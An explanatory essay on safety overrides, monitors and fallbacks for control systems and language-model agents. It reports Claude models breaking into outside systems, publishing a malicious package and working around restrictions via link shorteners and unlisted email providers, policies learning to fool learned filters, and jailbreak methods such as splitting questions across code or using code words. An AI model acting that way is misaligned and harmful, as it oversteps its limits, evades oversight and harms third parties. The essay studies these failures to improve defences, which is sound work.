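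Training through the filter improved performance. On a simulated car task, a policy trained through the filter scored 19.2 points and was safe in 100% of runs, compared with 9.0 points and 98.4% for a policy trained without it. Both were tested with the filter on. With the filter, a simulated humanoid stayed out of an area reserved for people in 99.95% of runs, compared with 80.4% for an unfiltered policy, and kept 97% of that policy's reward. When someone pushes the robot too hard for any action to be safe, the filter chooses the action with the least predicted harm, and the robot can fall away from the person. The filter is itself a learned network and has no formal guarantee.

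In *Learning When to Act* (May 2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues removed an override from training. Their policies choose a control command and how long to wait before sending the next one. Longer waits reduce communication but leave the machine uncorrected for longer. If a prediction shows the machine about to leave its limits, the override sends the fallback controller's command with the shortest possible wait, and the learner loses 100 points.

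Without the override and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a simple drone. The drone also strayed about three times as far sideways. The researchers removed the override and the penalty together, so it is unclear which had helped. When they replaced the override with a penalty whose weight adjusted itself during training, waits were 21% to 52% shorter than with the override, and violations reached 35% on the drone. This result is at odds with Hamilton and colleagues' preference for plain penalties, but those penalties had a fixed size.

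The study's best evidence that an override can teach safety comes from a more complex simulated drone. The finished policy did not trigger its override in any of the reported tests, even with 30% more or less mass or with disturbances to its thrust. It would have behaved the same way with the override switched off, so the policy itself kept the drone safe in those conditions. The fallback could not have kept it safe anyway, because it was unstable in the linear model of the drone at the update rate used. However, a version trained with only the adjusting penalty did equally well on this drone, so the override may not have been necessary.

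The studies also differ on which algorithms work better with overrides. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO, which learns only from its current policy's actions, gained more from an override than SAC, which reuses old experience. In Haroon and colleagues' tests, PPO failed, while methods that reuse old experience worked. Neither result is conclusive. Hamilton and colleagues' docking rewards had been chosen for PPO, and SAC hardly ever docked in any condition. Haroon and colleagues suspect that rare, large penalties suit methods that can replay them. Langlois and Everitt's theory also gives no reason to expect a simple divide between the two kinds of algorithm, since virtual Sarsa learns from its current policy but ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.

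### When an override teaches safety

To teach a policy to act safely instead of relying on the override, training must meet two conditions. First, a dangerous proposal must lower the policy's total reward, even when the override prevents the harm. Second, the algorithm must record the action the policy proposed, because if it records only the override's action, the policy already appears safe. Yang and colleagues' heavily weighted penalty met both conditions, as did the Neural Simplex Architecture. Hamilton and colleagues' penalty of 0.001 points per intervention met only the second.

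However, a penalty for interventions rewards the policy for not triggering the monitor, which it may be able to do without being safe. Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that would not respond to interruptions at all, but such agents can't learn from an override. The risk that the policy will evade the monitor is small for the emergency brake if its distance sensor is accurate, because the car can then avoid interventions only by keeping a safe distance. A learned monitor is easier to fool. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which the agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter. I would therefore penalise interventions only where the monitor measures the hazard directly, or where a separate check not used in training can confirm that the harm has fallen.

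It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. The convergence proofs assume a finite table of states and actions that the learner visits endlessly, and Hamilton and colleagues' networks had only two layers of 64 units. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Langlois and Everitt tested an older policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, with an override that favoured the actions to which the policy gave the lowest probability. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other algorithms and earned less reward than all of them, which Langlois and Everitt left for future work to explain. The Q-learning results therefore do not justify assuming that a language model will ignore its overrides.

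Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy with frozen weights generally doesn't adapt to a change in what its actions do, because the adapting happens in training. So a deployed language model will not gradually learn to avoid a monitor unless its developers train it further, perhaps on records of its own work. But unlike a pendulum controller, it can read a message that a command was blocked and try another approach within the same task.

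The argument about ties seems likely to carry over, since it doesn't depend on network size or the algorithm. If a monitor blocks a harmful command during training and the model gets the same reward as if it had never issued the command, that training gives it no incentive to stop issuing such commands.

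## Overrides for language-model agents

A language-model service can have the same parts as the car's emergency brake. The monitor is usually a classifier, a separate model that scores a conversation for signs of a particular harm. The fallback is a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. The switching rule is that the fallback takes over when the score rises above a blocking threshold.

An automatic brake's threshold follows from the car's stopping distance, but nobody can calculate the point at which a conversation about chemistry can no longer be made safe. Developers therefore set the threshold largely by deciding how many harmless requests they are willing to block. If the harm lies in the text itself, refusing works at any point in the conversation, because the model never writes the harmful text. But an agent that stops halfway through a job may do harm, just as a car that stops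 on a freeway may.

### Classifiers that read every conversation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers wrote rules in plain language that, for example, allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical-weapons agents. They then generated example conversations from the rules and trained the classifiers on them. The classifiers therefore learn an approximation of the rules and can misjudge cases where the rules are clear.

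Jailbreaks are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the company's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the rise in refusals on real traffic as not statistically significant.

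The first version checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. The attacker could also have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the output looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. These attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, one attack lowered a Claude model's score from 74% to 32%, but another lowered it only to 49%, and later attacks may reduce performance less.

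The new version uses a classifier that reads the output together with the input. This closed much of the gap but required 50% more compute. To reduce that, Cunningham and colleagues added a first classifier that uses less compute and passes only suspicious conversations to the second. If the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second on everything. A false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra compute, so the threshold for passing on a conversation can be low.

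The final design replaces the cheap classifier with a probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations the protected model has already computed. At each token (a word or part of a word) the probe calculates

probability of harm = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ contains the activations from every layer, W and b are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

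The probe has to judge an answer as the model writes it, but its training labels apply to whole conversations. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw score z over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position by e^z, divided by the sum of e^z over all positions. The harmless opening then has almost no weight in the harmful conversation, so the probe can score it as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, as it should, because a single alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

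If the probe's score exceeds its threshold, a separate classifier reads the conversation, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two make fairly different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone. During December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of every million requests, the probe sent about 55,000 to the classifier, and the system flagged about 500 for refusal.

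The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a vulnerability here if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
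| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1%. The drop in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third when measured against the table's rebuilt version of the old design, which had a rate of 0.073%. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

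The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears in the table, because it rests on few events. Testers found 13 vulnerabilities in the old design in 695,000 attempts and one in the final design in 198,000. If the final design were as vulnerable as the old one, testers would find 3.7 on average in that many attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack that worked on all eight questions, for the final design. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

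All these figures are measurements, and nobody has proved a bound on how often the classifiers miss a harmful request. An attacker can also retry, the weakness that Wan and colleagues identified in monitors with a small error rate per action.

OpenAI also screens requests in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first as a fast classifier that only determines whether the content concerns biology, and the second as a more compute-intensive check on the content that does. Anthropic's first stage screens for jailbreak attempts instead. Recognising a topic is probably easier than recognising a jailbreak attempt, but OpenAI's classifier also sends harmless biology questions to the second stage.

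### Passing requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the system had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

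A false alarm then means only that the user gets one model's answer instead of another's. Anthropic could therefore accept many more false alarms, and it set the thresholds to catch requests that it knew were probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the threshold reaches only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

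Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls in response on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

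Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so passing the request to it would still have provided that help unless its own safeguards blocked it. A weaker model is a safe fallback only for harms that require the stronger model's abilities. Nobody can prove which harms those are, so Anthropic estimates this by testing what each model can do.

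In biology, Anthropic began with a classifier that blocked almost everything and later narrowed it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the difficulty using the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A request for help with such research can look the same whether the person wants to make a medicine or a weapon. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. This reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, though that figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier missed. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

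Anthropic now chooses the fallback model according to the hazard. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes back, and the classifiers may then trigger again if the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch.

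Programmers who reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal by default and have to set up a fallback themselves. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers who did not search the logs would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work, and so measured the policy together with its override instead of the policy alone.

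At launch, some of Fable 5's safeguards were invisible to users. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic apologised for the choice within days and replaced the invisible safeguards with the visible fallback. Legitimate users can't correct a false alarm if they don't know that an override has acted.

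### A fallback that recovers

When the danger is the information in an answer, refusing or giving a weaker answer removes it. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) considers agents for which the danger is what happens after they act or refuse to act. If an agent steering a car refuses to act as it approaches an obstacle, the car hits the obstacle. The paper's override therefore needs a fallback that can steer and a monitor that intervenes while steering can still avoid the collision.

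They derive both from one function. Let ℓ(s) be the distance of the world's state s from failure, counted as negative once failure has occurred. For a shopping agent, ℓ could be the budget minus the cost of the cart. Let z be the agent's encoding of the text it has seen so far, which stands in for a state that it can't observe directly. For each action a, they define

Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), V(z′) }, with V(z) = max over a of Q(z, a),

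where s′ and z′ are the state and encoding after the action. V is the closest the agent will come to failure if it does its best to stay safe, as in Hamilton–Jacobi analysis. The monitor accepts an action if Q is positive. Otherwise, the fallback takes the action with the highest Q.

Suppose a cart contains items costing $35, $30, $25 and $5, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only two items before checkout. The agent proposes to remove the $5 item. Its best next step would then be to remove the $35 item, which would still leave $55 in the cart. If Q counts only the margin at checkout, its value for this proposal is −5, so the monitor rejects it although nothing has gone wrong yet. If the agent removes the $35 item first, it can then remove the $30 item and bring the total down to $30. Q for that first action is therefore 20, and the fallback can choose it.

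Nobody can compute Q exactly over all possible texts, so Pandya and colleagues train a small language model, with about a billion parameters, to estimate it by trial and error in a simulator. The score the model gives to each possible next token serves as Q. Repeated updates with the definition above need not settle on one answer, so training uses a discounted version:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }, with γ = 0.99.

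In the main test, a simulated car had to pass two obstacles without leaving the track. The car moved at a constant 10 m/s, so it could not brake. Every half second, a language model read a description of the car's position and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. In the first experiment, each candidate fallback drove the whole way.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the track |
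|---|---|---|
| Fallback trained with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model taught to copy that fallback | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' fallback, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model taught by another model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no training for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The fallback trained on outcomes came within eight percentage points of the one with access to the exact state. The language model trained on another model's judgements of each action did much worse, because the judging model could not identify which actions would lead to a crash later. The untrained models are now old, so the table doesn't show how a current model would drive.

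In the second experiment, three Llama models of different sizes drove a simulated car, and an override intervened only when its monitor flagged a move. Pandya and colleagues compared their guardrail with a monitor trained to predict whether the next move would cause a crash. Stopping the agent whenever this monitor predicted a crash gave the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, whereas a real car at that speed would have kept moving. The share of runs that reached the goal was no higher than without an override.

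Pairing the same monitor with a separate recovery policy did not help much either, even when that policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own. The reason is the geometry of the track. The obstacles have a radius of 10 metres, and the car's tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle has to start turning about 8.4 metres from its edge, because √((10 + 8.4)² + 12²) is 22, the sum of the two radii. But a monitor that looks one move ahead checks only 5 metres, so by the time it detects the danger, no policy could avoid the crash.

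The guardrail trained as one piece had the highest success rate with each of the three models. Pandya and colleagues trained it once and needed no access to the other models' weights, so, like Simplex, it can stay in place when someone replaces the policy.

The guardrail's weak point is that its monitor rejected only 56% of the actions from which the guardrail's own fallback would fail to recover (a true-negative rate of 0.56). It wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions from which the best possible fallback could have recovered. The monitor had learned quite well when a recovery was possible, but it overestimated the fallback's ability to carry one out. The monitor of the car on the wet road also overestimated its fallback. Pandya and colleagues offer no guarantee that their fallback will recover, though they note that statistical methods could provide one after training.

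In the shopping task, one of two other settings tested, the guardrail kept seven of eight carts within a $50 budget, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without any training for the task, and eight carts are too few to rank the methods.

In the last setting, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Like the F-16's warning systems, it depended on someone else to act. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct manoeuvre, so the guardrail only had to persuade the driver to follow it. Its advice raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to urgent warnings, the guardrail learned to stress the danger and put the manoeuvre in capitals, and the success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%.

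Training this kind of guardrail requires a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. Such a simulator is feasible for a car or a shopping cart but much harder to build for an agent that handles a company's email. The guardrail also covers only the failure its designers chose before training.

### Certificates for tool calls

Many agents can stop safely, and overrides for these agents can come with a proof. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) certify a limit on the probability that an agent will take an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, within a fixed number of tool calls (commands that the surrounding program carries out for the model). They derive the certificate from ordinary logs, without a simulator.

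The method replaces the agent's unlimited range of conversations with a small table:

1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the agent is in a protected directory or has permission to write. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. They sort the possible tool calls into types and list the states that each type could lead to. One type, HALT, stops the agent and hands over to a human.
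3. A program counts in the logs how often each call in each state led to each result.
4. It then calculates the highest risk of harm that is consistent with those counts, whatever the agent does.
5. If the risk exceeds the chosen budget, the program forbids one call in one state and repeats the calculation until the risk is low enough.

The counts give only estimates, so the calculation allows for error. For a call with k possible results, seen n times, the true probabilities differ from the observed ones by a total of at most

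β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2)·R/δ ) ),

where R is the number of state-and-call pairs and δ is the accepted chance that any of these bounds is wrong. Suppose a call has two possible results, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 4,000 uses without harm. With R = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.064. Half of that can shift to the harmful result, so the program has to assume that the call does harm up to 3.2% of the time. An agent that made the call ten times could then do harm with a probability of 28%. With a hundred times as many logs, the figure would be about 3%.

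If the logs contain too few uses of a call, the program assumes the worst result on the list. It therefore forbids untried calls that could lead to harm, even if the logs contain no accidents. The number n must also be fixed before anyone looks at the data, because agents choose their calls in response to earlier results, which would otherwise bias the count.

Let D(s) be the set of calls allowed in state s. The worst risk with k calls remaining is

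V_k(s) = max over a in D(s) of max over q of Σ q(s′)·V_{k−1}(s′),

where q ranges over all the result probabilities that the logs can't rule out. V is 1 in harmful states and 0 after a halt. Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, no agent restricted to the allowed calls exceeds this risk. An agent that remembers everything, or one that tries to cause harm, is covered too. A company can therefore replace the language model without computing a new certificate.

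The proof assumes that the chosen facts and the current call contain everything in the history that affects what happens next. It also assumes that harm is permanent, that halting is always possible and safe, that the environment responds the same way whichever model made the call, and that the list of possible results is complete.

Baheri and Wei first checked the method on a simulated grid of 49 squares, where they knew the true probabilities. With a risk budget of 10%, the certificate was 7.2% and the true worst-case risk 0.9%. In 200 further trials with fresh logs, the true risk never exceeded the certificate. However, the override in the first test was so cautious that it forbade about half of all moves.

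The second test used a file system in which the agent had to get confirmation and then make a change in a production directory. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a simple scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. The override built from these logs forbade only about four of the 96 state-call pairs, and it prevented an adversarial agent from doing harm. Another method treated the logged frequencies as exact, forbade nothing and certified zero risk, but the same agent succeeded in doing harm every time. A third method forbade every call seen fewer than ten times in a given state, which was safe but ruled out 80% of the pairs.

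Baheri and Wei then gave the task to three small Qwen language models, each at two settings for randomness, and to the scripted agent. In 39 of each agent's 150 runs, the first file it read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the override blocked a call, it prompted the agent to try again, and it halted the run after four blocked calls in a row.

| Agent (randomness off) | Harmful runs, no override | Harmful runs, override | Successful runs, no override | Successful runs, override |
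|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 runs with the override ended in harm. Without the override, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked runs. The override prevented all of these without lowering the model's success rate. The middle model did much better with the override. It tended to change file permissions before it had confirmation, and when the override blocked that call and let it try again, it got the confirmation first. Ending the run at the refusal would have lost this benefit. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden call until the override halted it.

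The finished override is a table of written rules, which ordinary code enforces on every tool call. One kind of rule in the sandbox forbids the agent from changing permissions in the production directory until it has confirmation. Engineers could also write such a table by hand, and the same calculation would give the remaining risk, because the theorem holds for any table. The rules in either table are much firmer than those behind Anthropic's classifiers, because the program that checks each call doesn't have to interpret them.

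That firmness depends on which facts are chosen. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact that records confirmation, a statistical test found that the history mattered in four of the seven pairs it could check. With the full set of facts, it found no sign of this in any of 15 pairs. The test can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but it can't establish that a set is complete. The theorem still applies if there is a small dependence on history, but the risk can then rise by up to Tη/2, where T is the number of calls and η measures the dependence. Over ten calls, an η of 0.01 could add five percentage points, the entire risk budget in the file-system test.

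The six tools in that test also made every call easy to classify. An agent with a command line can delete a file in many ways, including from inside a program it has just written. The monitor then has to recognise which commands delete files, and the certificate is only as reliable as that monitor. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving the agent a few narrow tools instead of a command line, but the agent can then do less.

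## Do overrides fail for capable general models?

The certified override in the file-system test had to handle six tools. A capable general model may have a command line, a web browser and a whole day to work on its own. The argument that no override can keep such a system safe has five premises:

1. Nobody can write down the relevant harms as a set of states that a program can check.
2. The monitor does not see or understand enough of what the model does.
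3. Nobody can predict the consequences of the model's actions far enough ahead to act in time.
4. No fallback is both trusted and competent to take over a half-finished task.
5. A capable model that pursues a blocked goal looks for another route.

Each premise contradicts a condition of the classical guarantee, so the proof doesn't cover a system if even one premise is true of it. The override may still be useful. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, have no such proof but stop most jailbreaks.

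The first four premises give reasons to expect gaps in an override, and the fifth gives a reason to expect that a model will find them. How much harm gets through depends largely on the fifth. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to cause some harm and an override blocks 990 of them. A model that picks one way at random and gives up if blocked causes the harm in 1% of attempts, but a model that keeps trying only has to find one of the remaining ten.

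### Writing down the harm

People can often recognise a harm that they can't define. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an Arbital article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the word "poisonous" as an example. We think of it as a single idea, but it covers a very complicated set of molecules that a short rule won't pick out.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, add that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, which the developer of a general model usually doesn't know. The FAA, for example, certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. A general model isn't built for one specific use, so much of the hazard analysis falls to the companies that build applications on it.

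However, an override can use any set of safe states, even one that leaves out many harmless states, so it doesn't need a description of every harm. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a set a viability domain. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system monitors a few quantities, such as pressure, temperature and flow, and doesn't need a detailed description of the reactor core. Yudkowsky similarly recommends letting an AI system choose only from approved kinds of action, rather than from everything not on a list of forbidden ones.

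Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September 2026 illustrate the difference. Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and no prompt specified which systems were in scope. A monitor would struggle to distinguish a wrongful break-in from a permitted one when the exercise consists of breaking in, but it could easily check whether a connection went to one of the exercise's own machines. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

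So the first premise was true of the harm but not of a boundary that would have contained it. Such boundaries also block harmless actions, and this one rules out every harmless use of the internet. Baheri and Wei prove that an override that only lets an agent halt meets any risk budget, an extreme case they call "safe and useless".

The first premise holds for some harms, because no boundary that prevents them leaves much of the benefit. The same sentence of medical advice may help one reader and injure another, depending on facts that neither the model nor the monitor has. An override could prevent the injuries by refusing all medical questions, but it would also withhold the good advice.

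### What the monitor can see

A monitor may need to be nearly as capable as the system it guards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that the guard on a self-driving car usually needs machine learning just to detect other vehicles. They suggest a chain of monitors. The first may use AI, and each later one is a simpler system that watches the one before it, down to one that engineers can verify by conventional means. This requires that the last monitor have something simple to check, such as a distance or a network address.

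Anthropic tested several monitors on three of its four incidents. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, and the classifiers that guard its coding tool during unattended work would have blocked two. The results are encouraging, but the developers already knew what the incidents looked like.

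Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterwards did worse in the most serious case, though they caught the other incidents. In that case, Mythos 5 had reasoned that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

The usual reply to the second premise is that monitors can improve along with the models. Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the commands it had run, one at a time and without the earlier work. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. A monitor can therefore judge better than an equally capable model, because it has no task to finish and hasn't read hours of reasoning in favour of one conclusion. It seems sensible to run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that sees only the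 actions and their results.

Greater ability doesn't solve every problem. A copy of the model used as a monitor may share its blind spots, and researchers have found that capable models can sometimes disguise harmful work from a monitor. The monitor also has to receive the evidence. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model had internet access. The company found that set in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, and discovered that it included a break-in from January.

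A monitor must also be very accurate when harms are rare. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs. A monitor that wrongly stopped one run in 10,000 would have stopped about 48,000 harmless runs in that collection. Developers could tolerate this error rate if a false alarm only triggered a second check, but not if each one ended a day's work.

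### Looking far enough ahead

Auto GCAS has to predict a few seconds of flight, whereas the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If a simulator predicted the result of each action correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, only 37% of its 100-action forecasts would be entirely correct. A forecast with mistakes can still warn of harm, but on the open internet the simulator would also have to predict what other people do.

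Baheri and Wei's override avoids most of this difficulty by guarding only irreversible actions. An agent editing a copy of a file can damage the copy any number of times, and the monitor needs to act only when the agent is about to overwrite the original. Like Auto GCAS, the monitor can wait until recovery is about to become impossible, without predicting everything that might follow.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on other people, though. In the most serious of the four incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had published three versions of a malicious package in the public library of Python software. An administrator can delete a package, but 15 systems had already installed this one, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to reach a security company's database. Publishing and sending email therefore belong on the list of irreversible actions. That list would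 include nearly every useful action for an agent whose job is to write to customers.

Harm can also build up from steps that are acceptable one at a time. A monitor that allows any payment below $100 will let an agent spend nearly $20,000 in 200 payments. Engineers can prevent this by adding the running total to the state the monitor checks. They can do the same for other quantities they anticipate and can measure, but not for the gradual effect of many conversations on someone's judgement.

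### Stopping halfway

A fallback for a general model only has to keep the system safe, not finish the model's work. One that could finish the work would need to be about as capable as the model, and engineers would then have little reason to trust it more. The simple controller in an aircraft just has to keep the plane flying safely, and for many agents it is enough to stop. Baheri and Wei's proof assumes that stopping is always possible and safe.

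Engineers can often arrange the work to make this assumption true. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and the override halts it after 6,000. If the agent deleted each record as it copied it, the records are now split between two databases, and neither works properly. If the agent deletes nothing until someone has checked all the copies, the old database still works and the company has lost only time.

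Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for test environments that works this way. If a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the command before it runs, ends the task (which harms nobody, since it is only a test) and alerts a human.

Models also need a way to stop by themselves. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, so it is unclear how much a working way to abort would have helped, but providing one takes little effort.

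The fourth premise does hold when the work can't pause. An agent that balances an electricity grid, or defends a hospital's network during an attack, may do more harm by stopping than by making a mistake. A person can take over only after working out what the agent has done, which may take too long. These agents need a conventional controller that can keep the essential service running, and for some kinds of work nobody has built one.

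### The nearest unblocked strategy

The first four premises would apply to a model that never reacted to its override, but Yudkowsky's argument concerns a system that does. In his example, an AI with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a large penalty for that, so the AI plans to use cocaine instead. When they penalise every known drug, it starts to design a new one. When they penalise forcing any drug on anyone, it considers building a separate machine to do so, then paying humans to do it, then advertising heroin.

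Let U(x) measure how well a plan x serves the AI's goal, and let B be the set of plans that the programmers have blocked. The AI chooses the plan outside B with the highest U(x). Suppose heroin scores 100, cocaine 99, a new drug 98 and taking out the rubbish 10. Blocking heroin lowers the AI's score by one point and hardly changes what it does. The AI goes back to taking out the rubbish only after the programmers have blocked every plan that scores above 10, and each gain in ability may add more such plans. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI seems safe after the last correction, until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit and comes up with the plan of altering people's brains directly.

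Arbital lists three conditions under which to expect this pattern. First, the system searches for whatever serves its goal, so it can replace a blocked plan with a similar one. Second, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar plans. Third, the designers have no exact definition of what they value. If they had one, they could have made it the goal.

The second condition fails in noughts and crosses. If the designers forbid the centre square, they can check the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. An agent with only a few narrow tools, like the six in Baheri and Wei's test, is similar because it can't find a seventh by searching. Giving the agent a command line makes the domain rich again.

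Yudkowsky wrote about penalties inside the AI's own goal, but an external override also leaves the AI searching for ways to achieve that goal. The main difference is that the AI has to discover the override, by running into it or reading about it. The evidence in Yudkowsky's article comes from human behaviour. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a very similar one that satisfies only the letter of the law.

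In the comments on the article, a critic whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul objects that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something and then patch it with penalties. He sees the story as a reason to reject that design rather than as a general problem for AI. Yudkowsky expects that advanced systems will end up searching for the best plan in a rich domain, whatever their designers intend. Today's language models have no written goal to maximise, which supports the critic's view of what people would build. But the first of the three conditions only requires a search that can find a similar plan, and recent incidents show models doing that.

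### What Claude did when something blocked it

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or fee requirement for data, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases found, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Its use of link shorteners is close to a textbook example of the nearest unblocked strategy, because it still fetched the page and changed only the form of the address.

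Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and reports minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected.

Without those numbers, the word "most" is easy to misread. Suppose Claude met a restriction 10,000 times, stopped 9,990 times and worked around it ten times. A review that looks for unintended actions would find the ten workarounds and perhaps a few other cases, so most of its findings would be workarounds even though Claude had nearly always stopped. The report shows that the behaviour happens in practice, but not how often.

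The break-ins contain longer chains of the same kind. To publish its package, Mythos 5 had to register an email address, which required a phone number. It tried to pay for one with login details for payment services and then with cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free provider of disposable email addresses that was missing from the Python library's list of forbidden providers.

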